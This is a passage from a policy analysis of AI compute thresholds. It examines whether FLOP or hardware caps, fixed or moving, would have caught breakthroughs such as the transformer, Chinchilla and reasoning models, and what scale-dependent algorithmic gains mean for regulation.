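| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (training compute of GPT-3) | 35 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 |

If the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues limited only training, researchers could have developed two-thirds of these methods below the threshold for requiring approval (10^22 FLOP) and the rest below the threshold for a ban (10^24 FLOP). This supports restricting research separately, as the draft does.

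Barnett estimates that a limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half of the methods. This estimate is less certain because he has no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 methods, including ten of the twelve that used more than 10^22 FLOP. Researchers could also have stayed within the limit by running fewer chips for longer. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

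### Methods that need hardware but few operations

Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these are more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to check that the results were as good. They only had to run a few steps and measure speed or memory use.

Some of these methods still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2019, divides the data a training run keeps in memory among many chips, so that no chip needs a full copy. They tested it on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. PTD-P combines several ways of splitting a model across chips, and its developers used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

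A FLOP threshold would miss both experiments, however low it was set. A limit on hardware capacity would do better, but mainly for methods of training large models across many chips. Of the 23 methods with a hardware figure, six used clearly more than 16 H100s' worth, and all six are of this kind. They are important to companies with big clusters, but none is a new kind of AI. The transformer needed far less hardware than any of the six.

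### Whether experiments are getting bigger

Barnett found that the compute used to develop a method grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.9 to 3.4, after leaving out the nine negligible cases. Hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold a year, but computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year over the same period, so researchers were also spending more.

If the trend continues, the median method will take about 10^24 FLOP to develop in 2028, 10^25 in about 2030, and 10^26 in about 2033. Even then, most methods might not cross a threshold, since researchers would divide that total among many models. The trend also reflects the compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. A team with a thousand chips will probably run bigger experiments than a team with eight, even if eight would have been enough.

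Barnett likewise says that his totals are lower bounds on the compute researchers used, because papers rarely report failed experiments or early exploration. But he notes that researchers under a cap could have been more careful, so the work might have required less compute than his totals. The spending figures from OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai suggest that the unreported compute could be large.

His list also leaves out a lot of relevant work. It covers only pre-training, so it excludes learning from human feedback and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. It can't include methods that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept secret. It also counts only the paper that introduced each method, not the later work that showed it still helped in larger models. This last omission matters most here, because a regulator would have the best chance of noticing those later runs.

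Most of the 36 methods are also modest improvements, such as a slightly better way to normalise the numbers inside a network, rather than paradigm shifts like the transformer. To find out whether a threshold would have caught the big changes, we need a shorter list that goes back further.

### Nine breakthroughs

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems. Most of the figures in the next table come from the data behind Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which cover much the same systems. Those figures count only each system's final training run, but for Chinchilla the table uses Barnett's total for all the experiments.

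The scale-up is the first listed system that used the method with roughly 100 times as much compute, or more.

| Breakthrough | First demonstration | Compute (FLOP) | Largest listed run that year (FLOP) | Ratio | Scale-up | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet: deep networks for recognising images | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1 | AlphaGo, October 2015 | 37 |
| DQN: learning video games by reward | December 2013 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^18 | 1/570 | AlphaGo, October 2015 | 22 |
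| GANs: image generation by two competing networks | June 2014 | 5.2 × 10^17 | 8.5 × 10^18 | 1/16 | BigGAN, September 2018 | 51 |
| Attention: focusing on the relevant words when translating | September 2014 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 8.5 × 10^18 | 1/5 | Google's translation system, September 2016 | 24 |
| ResNet: shortcuts that make very deep networks trainable | December 2015 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 3.8 × 10^20 | 1/32 | Google's translation system, September 2016 | 9 |
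| Mixture of experts: using only part of a network at a time | January 2017 | 9.4 × 10^19 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 1/3,600 | GShard, June 2020 | 41 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10^18 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 1/46,000 | GPT-2, February 2019 | 20 |
| GPT: pre-training on ordinary text, then fine-tuning | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 3.0 × 10^21 | 1/170 | GPT-2, February 2019 | 8 |
| Chinchilla: balancing model size and data | March 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | At least 10^24 | 1/10 or less | Same paper | 0 |

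The figure for the transformer is lower than Barnett's because it covers one model instead of all of them. Learning from human feedback, diffusion models (now a standard way to generate images) and the first scaling laws for language models would also belong in this table, but neither data set has an estimate for them.

### Today's thresholds

None of the nine breakthroughs would have crossed a threshold now in force. The Chinchilla experiments came closest, but they fell short of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by a factor of 95. The transformer's final training run fell short by a factor of more than a million.

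This test is rather unfair, because no government that wanted to watch the largest runs of 2012 would have chosen a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Even the largest run of 2017, which trained DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, was about 30 times too small to reach it. Human Progress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months* quotes a comparison in which Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the large model that Google released 11 years after AlexNet, used 100 million times as much compute as AlexNet did.

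### A threshold that moves with the frontier

A fairer test is whether each experiment used at least a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run. Kumar and Manning's forecast included a similar moving threshold.

AlexNet and the attention paper would have crossed the threshold. GANs fall short by a factor of 1.6, which is too close to call because Sevilla and colleagues expect most of their estimates to be right only to within a factor of about two. Chinchilla's experiments reach the threshold at best, but the same team went on to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and would probably have crossed it. ResNet falls short by a factor of three. The other four fall short by much more, and the transformer is the furthest below the threshold.

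Some of these results depend on which systems we compare against. Sevilla and colleagues warn that a few outliers tend to dominate the record for the largest run, and in 2015 and 2017 the outliers were DeepMind's Go programs. If we exclude game-playing systems, the largest run of 2015 was a speech recogniser at 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and ResNet easily crosses the threshold. On the same basis, the largest run of 2017 was an image classifier at 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, so mixture of experts crosses it too.

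The transformer would not have crossed the threshold, whether we count only its final run or all its experiments. The final run used 1/65 of the compute of that image classifier, and all the experiments together used about 1/12.

Regulators could also rank systems by training compute instead of comparing each with the largest. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten when it came out. GANs would have ranked about third and ResNet about fourth, but the transformer would have ranked no higher than 13th. Its true rank was probably much lower, because the ranking includes only systems that somebody later considered notable.

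Choosing different breakthroughs would change the score a little. Sequence-to-sequence learning, a 2014 method for turning one string of words into another, would have passed the one-tenth test. Dropout (2012), which helps networks generalise, and word2vec (2013), which represents words as lists of numbers, would have failed. Some first demonstrations would have crossed a moving threshold, but others, including the one that turned out to matter most, would not.

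### Whether AlexNet was near the frontier of 2012

Sevilla and colleagues list AlexNet among the systems trained with more compute than any before them, even though it is the standard example of a breakthrough on very little hardware. It was trained on two GTX 580s, which were gaming graphics cards.

The obvious rival is the Google network that Hooker uses as an example. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) reports that training it took three days. The paper's summary doesn't give a FLOP total, and Sevilla and colleagues don't include the network, but we can roughly estimate the total.

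Google's run used 16,000 cores for three days, or about 4.1 billion core-seconds. To match AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, each core had to average about 110 million operations per second. A server core of the time could peak at perhaps 10 to 20 billion, so Google's run was bigger unless its cores averaged only around 1% of their peak. It was more than ten times bigger if they averaged over 1.1 billion, which is 5% to 11% of their peak. Training across a thousand machines was very inefficient in 2012, so the run may or may not have been that much bigger.

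AlexNet therefore probably wasn't the largest run of its year, but it was close to the frontier and may well have passed the one-tenth test. Two graphics cards were enough to get that close because hardly anyone had yet spent much on training neural networks. In 2017, the transformer's final run used about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet's, but by then the largest listed run had grown by a factor of around 700,000.

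AlexNet also wasn't really the first demonstration of deep learning on graphics chips. Sevilla and colleagues point out that researchers had already been training neural networks on them for at least seven years. In 2010 a Swiss team used one to train a network that beat previous results at recognising handwritten digits. That run took about 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP, roughly a 470th of the largest listed run of 2010, and the computing cost about one US cent. If we count that run as the first demonstration, AlexNet was a scale-up, and deep learning is another breakthrough that a moving threshold would have missed.

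### Sutskever on how few chips research needs

Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet paper, co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, a research company with no products. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it is "far from obvious that you need the absolutely largest amount of compute" for research. His examples were AlexNet, which used two GPUs, and the transformer, which used between 8 and 64. He thought 64 GPUs from 2017 would equal about two of today's. He added that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was arguably not the most compute-heavy system in the world either.

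Barnett's figures support his claim about the transformer and suggest that he understated it. Sixty-four P100s have less capacity than one H100, and he says the transformer used eight P100s. AlexNet is a weaker example because, as discussed above, using two GPUs in 2012 put it near the frontier.

Sutskever also said that in the 1990s some researchers had good ideas but could run only tiny demonstrations, which convinced no one. This is a problem for any plan to catch breakthroughs at their first demonstration, because a regulator would have had little reason to take those results more seriously than other experts did.

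Patel replied that the transformer didn't become famous immediately, and that people adopted it because it kept working as others tried it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how Safe Superintelligence, with less compute than its rivals, would tell which of 50 ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that the company had enough compute to convince itself and others.

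His company's success depends on that being true, so he isn't neutral. "Enough" here is also a lot of computing. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion. If it spent all of that on computing, it could pay for about ten runs of 10^26 FLOP, at $2 per chip-hour and 20% utilisation. It could afford to cross every threshold in force, although its founder doesn't think the research requires it.

### How long the scale-ups took

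The last column of the breakthroughs table shows how much earlier a regulator could have learned of each method by noticing the first demonstration instead of the scale-up. The median is 22 months, and the range is from zero to more than four years. None of the scaled-up systems was dangerous in the way that current laws address, so these figures show only how much extra warning an early alert might have given, not the lead time before a dangerous system.

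The transformer's history is the most useful because it goes all the way to today's thresholds:

| System | Date | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the first transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10^18 | 1 |
| BERT-Large | October 2018 | 2.9 × 10^20 | 39 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 200 |
| Megatron-BERT | September 2019 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 7,700 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 42,000 |
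| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.7 million |

If the threshold had been a tenth of the year's largest training run, Google's BERT-Large would have fallen a few percent short in 2018, and Nvidia's Megatron-BERT would have easily crossed it in 2019. The regulator would have heard about a large transformer about 27 months after the original transformer paper, but eight months before GPT-3 and three and a half years before GPT-4. No model would have crossed the EU's fixed threshold until GPT-4, almost six years after the paper.

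This is fairly good evidence that watching large training runs is enough, as long as the threshold moves. A regulator who missed the first transformer would have lost more than two years of warning, but would still have had plenty of time before transformers could do anything very worrying.

However, developers scaled up three of the nine methods in under a year. GPT took eight months, ResNet took nine, and the Chinchilla paper reported both the small-scale results and the scale-up. A company that already has a large cluster can scale up a promising method as soon as it has the results. But MoE models took over three years, even though Google had both the idea and the hardware from the start.

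The intervals also run from one publication to another. In the 2010s, AI companies usually published their methods, so anyone could read about the transformer in June 2017. If a company keeps a method secret, outsiders may not learn of it until the company releases the scaled-up model, however long it has been working on the method.

None of the nine breakthroughs gave a system dangerous abilities at the scale of its first demonstration, and all of them became much more useful with more compute. That agrees with Greenblatt's expectation that a large run will come first. But Byrnes expects a method that is dangerous on a few chips. Such a method would be the first of its kind, so these nine cases are weak evidence that it can't exist.

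### The false alarms from a lower threshold

A regulator could have caught the transformer in 2017 by setting the compute threshold low enough, but a threshold that low would also have flagged many projects that turned out not to matter.

The next table applies lower and lower moving thresholds to the nine breakthroughs. The last column shows how many of the 45 systems on Epoch AI's list published from 2012 to 2018 would have crossed each threshold.

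| Threshold, as a share of the year's largest run | First demonstrations caught, out of 9 | Listed systems flagged, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2 | 17 |
| 1/100 | 5 | 27 |
| 1/1,000 | 7 | 36 |
| 1/50,000 | 9 | 42 |

With the threshold at a tenth, the regulator would have had two or three listed systems a year to look into. Most were not first demonstrations, although several, including the Go programs, mattered for other reasons. Lowering the threshold to a hundredth seems worthwhile, since it would catch three more breakthroughs with ten more flags.

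But the list covers only notable systems, which make up a smaller share of the runs a regulator would see as the threshold falls. Few people could afford a run near the frontier, and those who did one usually published something important. Almost any research group could afford a run the size of the transformer's. Epoch AI estimates that the computing for the transformer's final training run cost about $40 to $110 in 2020 dollars, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

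Nobody counted the runs as large as the transformer's in 2017, but a rough estimate is possible. A machine with eight P100s, running at a third of its peak speed, could finish one in about three days. If the world's universities and companies had a thousand such machines and used them half the time, they could have done about 60,000 of these runs in a year, of which perhaps two or three introduced a method as important as those in the table.

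The regulator would also have had to pick out the transformer paper from the many others that year that reported an improvement on a standard test. The paper presented a translation system that performed better than its rivals while using less compute, and the system's FLOP count did not indicate how important the transformer would become.

A threshold fixed at the 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP used for the transformer would be useless today, because a single H100 at half of peak speed can do that much in about four hours. A threshold that scales with the largest training run isn't much better. If the largest run is 10^26 FLOP, a threshold at 1/46,000 of that is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which costs around $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour and 20% utilisation. OpenAI's estimated research compute for 2024 would be enough for more than 700,000 runs of that size.

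## Whether the largest gains appear only at scale

Some methods help small models only a little but large models a lot, so regulators might overlook an important method even if they examined both the results and the FLOP counts of small experiments. If most breakthroughs are like this, nobody could recognise one until somebody tried it in a fairly large run, and it would matter less for oversight that first demonstrations need little compute.

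### Gains that grow with compute

A compute-equivalent gain is more accurately described as a function of compute, f(C), than as the single number, such as tenfold, used so far. If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new method reaches it with C/f(C). For example, if a model takes 10^20 FLOP to train with the old method and 2 × 10^19 with the new one, then f(10^20) = 5.

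A method is *scale-invariant* if f(C) is the same for every C. Researchers can measure the gain on a small model and expect it to hold for a large one. A method is *scale-dependent* if f(C) grows with C. A small experiment then understates the gain at larger scale.

Scaling laws show how this can happen. A language model's loss (its average error in predicting text) tends to follow

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

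where E is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A new method that lowers A and leaves α alone gives a constant gain. If it raises α, the loss falls faster as compute grows, and the gain is proportional to C^(1 − α_old/α_new), which keeps growing.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

The usual starting point is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who fitted a scaling law to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, this comes to about 22,000-fold. (Later papers often date the figure from 2012, when the data begin.)

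The transformer's own gain is an estimated 7.2-fold for a run of 10^25 FLOP and 6.6-fold for one of 10^22. These figures are close largely because the formula behind them assumes that transformers cut the loss by the same proportion at every size, so they can't show whether the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000-fold total too. They had not observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data, and they warned that recent methods might do little or nothing for models much smaller than today's. The total therefore doesn't mean that anyone can now train a tiny model to match a huge one.

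### Two changes behind most of the progress

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They began with ablations on a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, changing one component at a time and measuring the compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
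| AdamW, a method for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | The original schedule | Under 1.05 |

The components also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the older network design with a transformer, gives a predicted gain of 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T. Testing parts one by one can therefore exaggerate what each contributed. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenisers, they could explain a gain of only about 76-fold in small models, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

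They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew. They compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time and was standard before the transformer. Loss fell with compute with an exponent α of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The transformer's gain was 7.9-fold at a loss of 3.4 and 29-fold at a loss of 2.5, where both losses exclude the irreducible part. Extrapolated to the compute that notable models used in 2017, the gain was about 77-fold. The exponents imply that the gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

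A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. The tested improvements since 2017 therefore seem close to scale-invariant, at least as a group.

Their other scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla correction. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that implied developers should spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. The Chinchilla paper found in 2022 that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues used the two formulas to calculate the gain from this correction, without training any models. By their equation, the gain is about 1x (no improvement) at 10^19 FLOP, 3.4x at 10^22 and, if the equation holds that far, about 46x at 10^25.

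They estimated that notable models in 2023 took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train. At that level, the switch from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, Chinchilla gives 3.7-fold and the scale-invariant changes give 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for about 3.1 of the 3.5 powers of ten in that total, or 88%.

This changes how we should read the eight-month halving time. Byrnes gives a hypothetical in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then done nothing but train larger ones. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold as the models grew, the usual measurement would show years of steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody had improved the algorithm.

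### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

All of these models were tiny, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 1.6 to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips. Training the largest transformer took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The estimate for 2023 extrapolates from that amount of compute by a factor of about 65,000.

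Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to almost 36,000. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. An earlier version of the work, summarised in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributed 91% of the gain to them at 2025 compute levels. Their exact share is uncertain, but the claim that they account for most of the gain is more robust.

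Researchers may also not have tuned LSTMs well enough. They spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so a better training recipe might narrow the gap.

The total could also err in the other direction, because it counts mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argued that comparisons understate this gain unless each kind of model gets its own best balance of size and data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one later study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

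I trust the direction of the result more than any of the numbers. But the history consists mainly of two changes to language models, one of which corrected an earlier mistake, and that is a small sample for predicting the next paradigm shift.

### Whether small tests can predict large gains

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, similarly distinguished "compute-dependent" from "compute-independent" methods. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, both of which they called compute-dependent. They estimated gains of about 1.7 each for layer normalisation and rotary encoding, which they called compute-independent.

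They also trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Their classification | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
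| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The compute-dependent methods improved with size, but neither showed a clear benefit. The gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods shrank, and the combined gain fell by almost half. The experiments covered only two model sizes and stopped training well before the models had finished learning, so they are weak evidence about what happens at 10^25 FLOP. The sparse attention result is also odd, because the larger model reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's own definition should give a gain of at least 1.

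Henry Josephson, one of the paper's co-authors, went further in an article for Epoch AI, writing that the largest advances had needed "large amounts of compute to develop and validate". If so, a regulator who monitored large runs would be looking where the largest advances are made.

A reader objected in the comments that the three largest advances in the paper (the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention) all came from tiny experiments. The reader put these experiments at around 10^19 FLOP, or an hour on one H100, which is seven orders of magnitude below a frontier run. On this view, the important question is whether researchers can use small experiments to predict that a method will work in a large model, and it matters little whether the method works equally well at every scale.

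The arithmetic is roughly right. A run of 10^19 FLOP is seven orders of magnitude smaller than one of 10^26, though it would take an H100 between five and six hours at half of peak speed. Barnett's total for all the transformer experiments, 4 × 10^19 FLOP, would take about 22 hours, and the original mixture-of-experts run would take about two days. These times are still too short to support the claim that the methods needed large amounts of compute to develop.

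The transformer's gain could also be calculated from the start. Sanderson and colleagues took their estimate of a 20- to 50-fold gain from the original paper, in which the larger transformer used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and performed about as well as a rival that used 1.2 × 10^21. (The transformer's figure in Epoch AI's data is about a third as large.) A regulator who had calculated this gain in 2017 would have had a much better reason to single out the paper than its translation score alone.

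Multi-query attention is a poor example for either side. It is meant to make a trained model more efficient to run, and the 2019 paper that introduced it already reported a twelvefold speed-up in generating text. That benefit would not show up in training loss at any scale.

The Chinchilla correction fits Josephson's account better. It brought almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, and the experiments behind it took about 10^23 FLOP. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that researchers took two years to find the mistake partly because it made little difference until training runs were huge, and partly because the experiments needed to find it were so expensive.

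### What careful small experiments can show

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that small tests can reveal how a method scales. Many researchers had concluded that scaling laws were unreliable for models below about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues found that the laws hold for models as small as 4 million parameters, provided that researchers tune the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate).

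The tuning takes far more work than most researchers put in. No scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. One appeared with 64 combinations, but it became accurate only with 256. Small models are especially sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An outsider who saw a few badly tuned runs could easily mistake a good method for a poor one, or the reverse.

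They tested their approach on the choice between normalising before and after each layer of a transformer, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Using models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, they correctly found that normalising before each layer works better as models grow. The experiments used about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model. If each of those runs used 20 tokens per parameter, the total is about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in around ten hours at the speed the draft treaty assumes.

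However, the result became ambiguous when they extrapolated further. Normalising after each layer appeared to do better eventually if they let each method have its own irreducible loss, but it never did if they assumed the same irreducible loss for both. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods near the sizes that researchers have tested, and using several kinds of evidence together. Their approach also assumes that the training data stay the same, so it can't be used to compare datasets.

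Even a correct prediction of a large model's loss wouldn't reveal its dangerous abilities, since some abilities appear only with a lot of compute, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) also notes.

In reply to a similar argument from the researcher Tom Davidson, Josephson suggests that leading companies find scale-dependent methods through "mid-scale" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s running for a week at half of peak speed perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is thousands of times more than the transformer's final run took, but less than 1/300 of the EU's threshold. A method may therefore need a fairly large test before anyone is confident in it, and that test may still fall below every threshold.

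### A method that starts with a twofold gain

Suppose a new method has a gain of 2 at 10^19 FLOP and 100 at 10^25 FLOP, and that the gain grows by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute. That factor is about 1.9, close to the factor for transformers over LSTMs.

| Old method's compute (FLOP) | Gain | New method's compute for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 0.5 | 1.8 × 10^17 |
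| 10^18 | 1.0 | 9.6 × 10^17 |
| 10^19 | 2 | 5 × 10^18 |
| 10^22 | 14 | 7 × 10^20 |
| 10^25 | 100 | 10^23 |

The new method would look like a failure at 10^17 FLOP, and a regulator who saw only the experiment at 10^19 FLOP would notice nothing unusual. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that every frontier company regularly finds improvements of about 1.2-fold and sometimes of about twofold. The normalisation and AdamW results in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations were nearly as large, and neither seems to have led to anything like a hundredfold gain.

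If a developer used the new method with 10^25 FLOP, the model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^27 FLOP using the old method. The run would reach the EU's threshold, and capability tests should show that the model was far ahead of others trained with similar compute. Monitoring large runs would work best in this scenario, because the regulator would catch the method when its importance first became obvious.

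The developer might know much earlier. Its researchers could test the method at 10^17, 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP and see the gain rise from 0.5 to 1 to 2. Together, the three tests would take less than a day on one H100, although proper tuning would take many times longer. The researchers couldn't be sure that the trend would continue for another six orders of magnitude, but they would have good reason to try a bigger run. A regulator would need to see the whole series to draw the same conclusion.

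A method like this would also widen the gap between large and small developers. If one developer has a hundred times as much compute as another and both adopt the method, the larger one's effective lead would grow to about 600-fold. That strengthens Pilz and colleagues' argument that the biggest spenders usually come first. But smaller developers could then use 10^23 FLOP to get results that used to take 10^25.

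### Limits on training and limits on research

Forethought, a research group, considers what scale-dependence would mean for two kinds of policy. One is a cap on the size of training runs. If much of the threefold yearly progress that worries Scher and colleagues came from training larger models, that progress should slow under a cap. The cap would then work better than its supporters expect, and they would have less need to restrict research.

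Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025, when compute was growing, with a 155-fold gain for models held at 10^18 FLOP. The second gain is about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would take a little over seven years to fall a hundredfold, compared with about four years at threefold a year. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so progress would be much slower still without another change of that size.

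The other policy is to hold back new methods while allowing training runs to grow. The plan *AI 2040*, for example, would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought expects this to work less well than its supporters hope, because larger runs make scale-dependent methods easier to find. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM a hundredfold, compared with a thousandfold for a well-built one. Researchers would need little judgement to notice a gain that large.

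The argument about caps depends on where the cap is. The draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, which leaves a lot of room for scale-dependent gains. In the example above, a developer using the new method with 10^24 FLOP would match a model trained with about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP using the old method. The cap would stop the gain from growing, but it wouldn't prevent that jump. A cap could also hide a method's full potential from everyone, including regulators, until somebody broke the rules or governments raised the limit.

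Forethought acknowledges that it has to assume a lot. The gain from reinforcement learning for reasoning may also depend on scale, but nobody has measured how it changes with compute. Some improvements instead become less useful as scale increases. One study found that filtering training data helps small models but eventually harms large ones. Different methods may also become useful at different scales, so progress between 2012 and 2023 may be a poor guide to what researchers will find at 10^27 FLOP or more.

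Scale-dependence also doesn't rule out the kind of method Byrnes expects. Such a method might already be dangerous in a run below every current compute threshold, even if its gain kept growing at larger scales.

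## What reasoning models show

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024, nearly a year after the first compute threshold was introduced. Reasoning models are therefore the one major change in method that thresholds have had a real chance to catch.

### How developers train them

To make a reasoning model, developers start with an ordinary language model and add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model. In each training step the model receives 32 questions and writes 16 answers to each. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against tests. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong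 one, and there is a separate reward for following the required layout.

The training algorithm then scores each answer relative to the others for the same question:

score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Leaving aside the reward for layout, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the high-scoring answers more likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore works much better on a model that can already solve some of the problems.

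DeepSeek trained its language model V3 this way for 10,400 steps, without showing it any worked solutions by people. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then trained the released model, R1, in several further stages to make its answers more readable and more useful for general tasks.

The answers also grew much longer during training, as the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Longer answers need more inference compute because each token takes a similar amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens when it reasoned at length.

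### The small experiments that came first

By 2022, researchers had found that language models solved more problems, without any additional training, if the prompt included a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had also published a paper that described its training algorithm as an existing one modified to use less compute. A regulator reading that paper would have had little reason to expect a new kind of model.

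OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. A chart OpenAI later published shows that an early version of o1, with about a thousandth of the final version's reasoning training, scored around 25% on AIME. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9% in DeepSeek's tests. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that OpenAI could see the method working long before it did the full run.

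DeepSeek tried its method on a model with 30 billion parameters, using Nvidia A100 chips, before it moved to the full-sized model. In its paper, DeepSeek described the results as promising enough to "confidently scale up". First demonstrations usually follow this pattern, but both companies needed a capable language model to begin with. An experiment that uses little compute can therefore still depend on a much larger training run that someone has already done.

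That also makes it hard to say how much compute the first demonstration took. The reinforcement learning added little compute, but nobody could have done it on an untrained model the size of the original transformer. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* attributes most of the difficulty to building a good, cheap base model.

### What a threshold would have seen

Epoch AI originally estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the 3 × 10^24 used to pre-train V3. That now looks too high, because Epoch assumed 65,536 answers per training step, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and the actual number was 512. DeepSeek has also disclosed that turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, about 5% of the chip-hours for V3. If the H800s ran at 20% of an H100's peak speed, that is roughly 10^23 FLOP.

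The table compares four reasoning models with the EU's threshold and the one shared by California, New York and Illinois. The total for o1 is a speculative estimate from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. Llama-Nemotron Ultra is Nvidia's reasoning version of one of Meta's Llama models, and Grok 4 is from Elon Musk's xAI.

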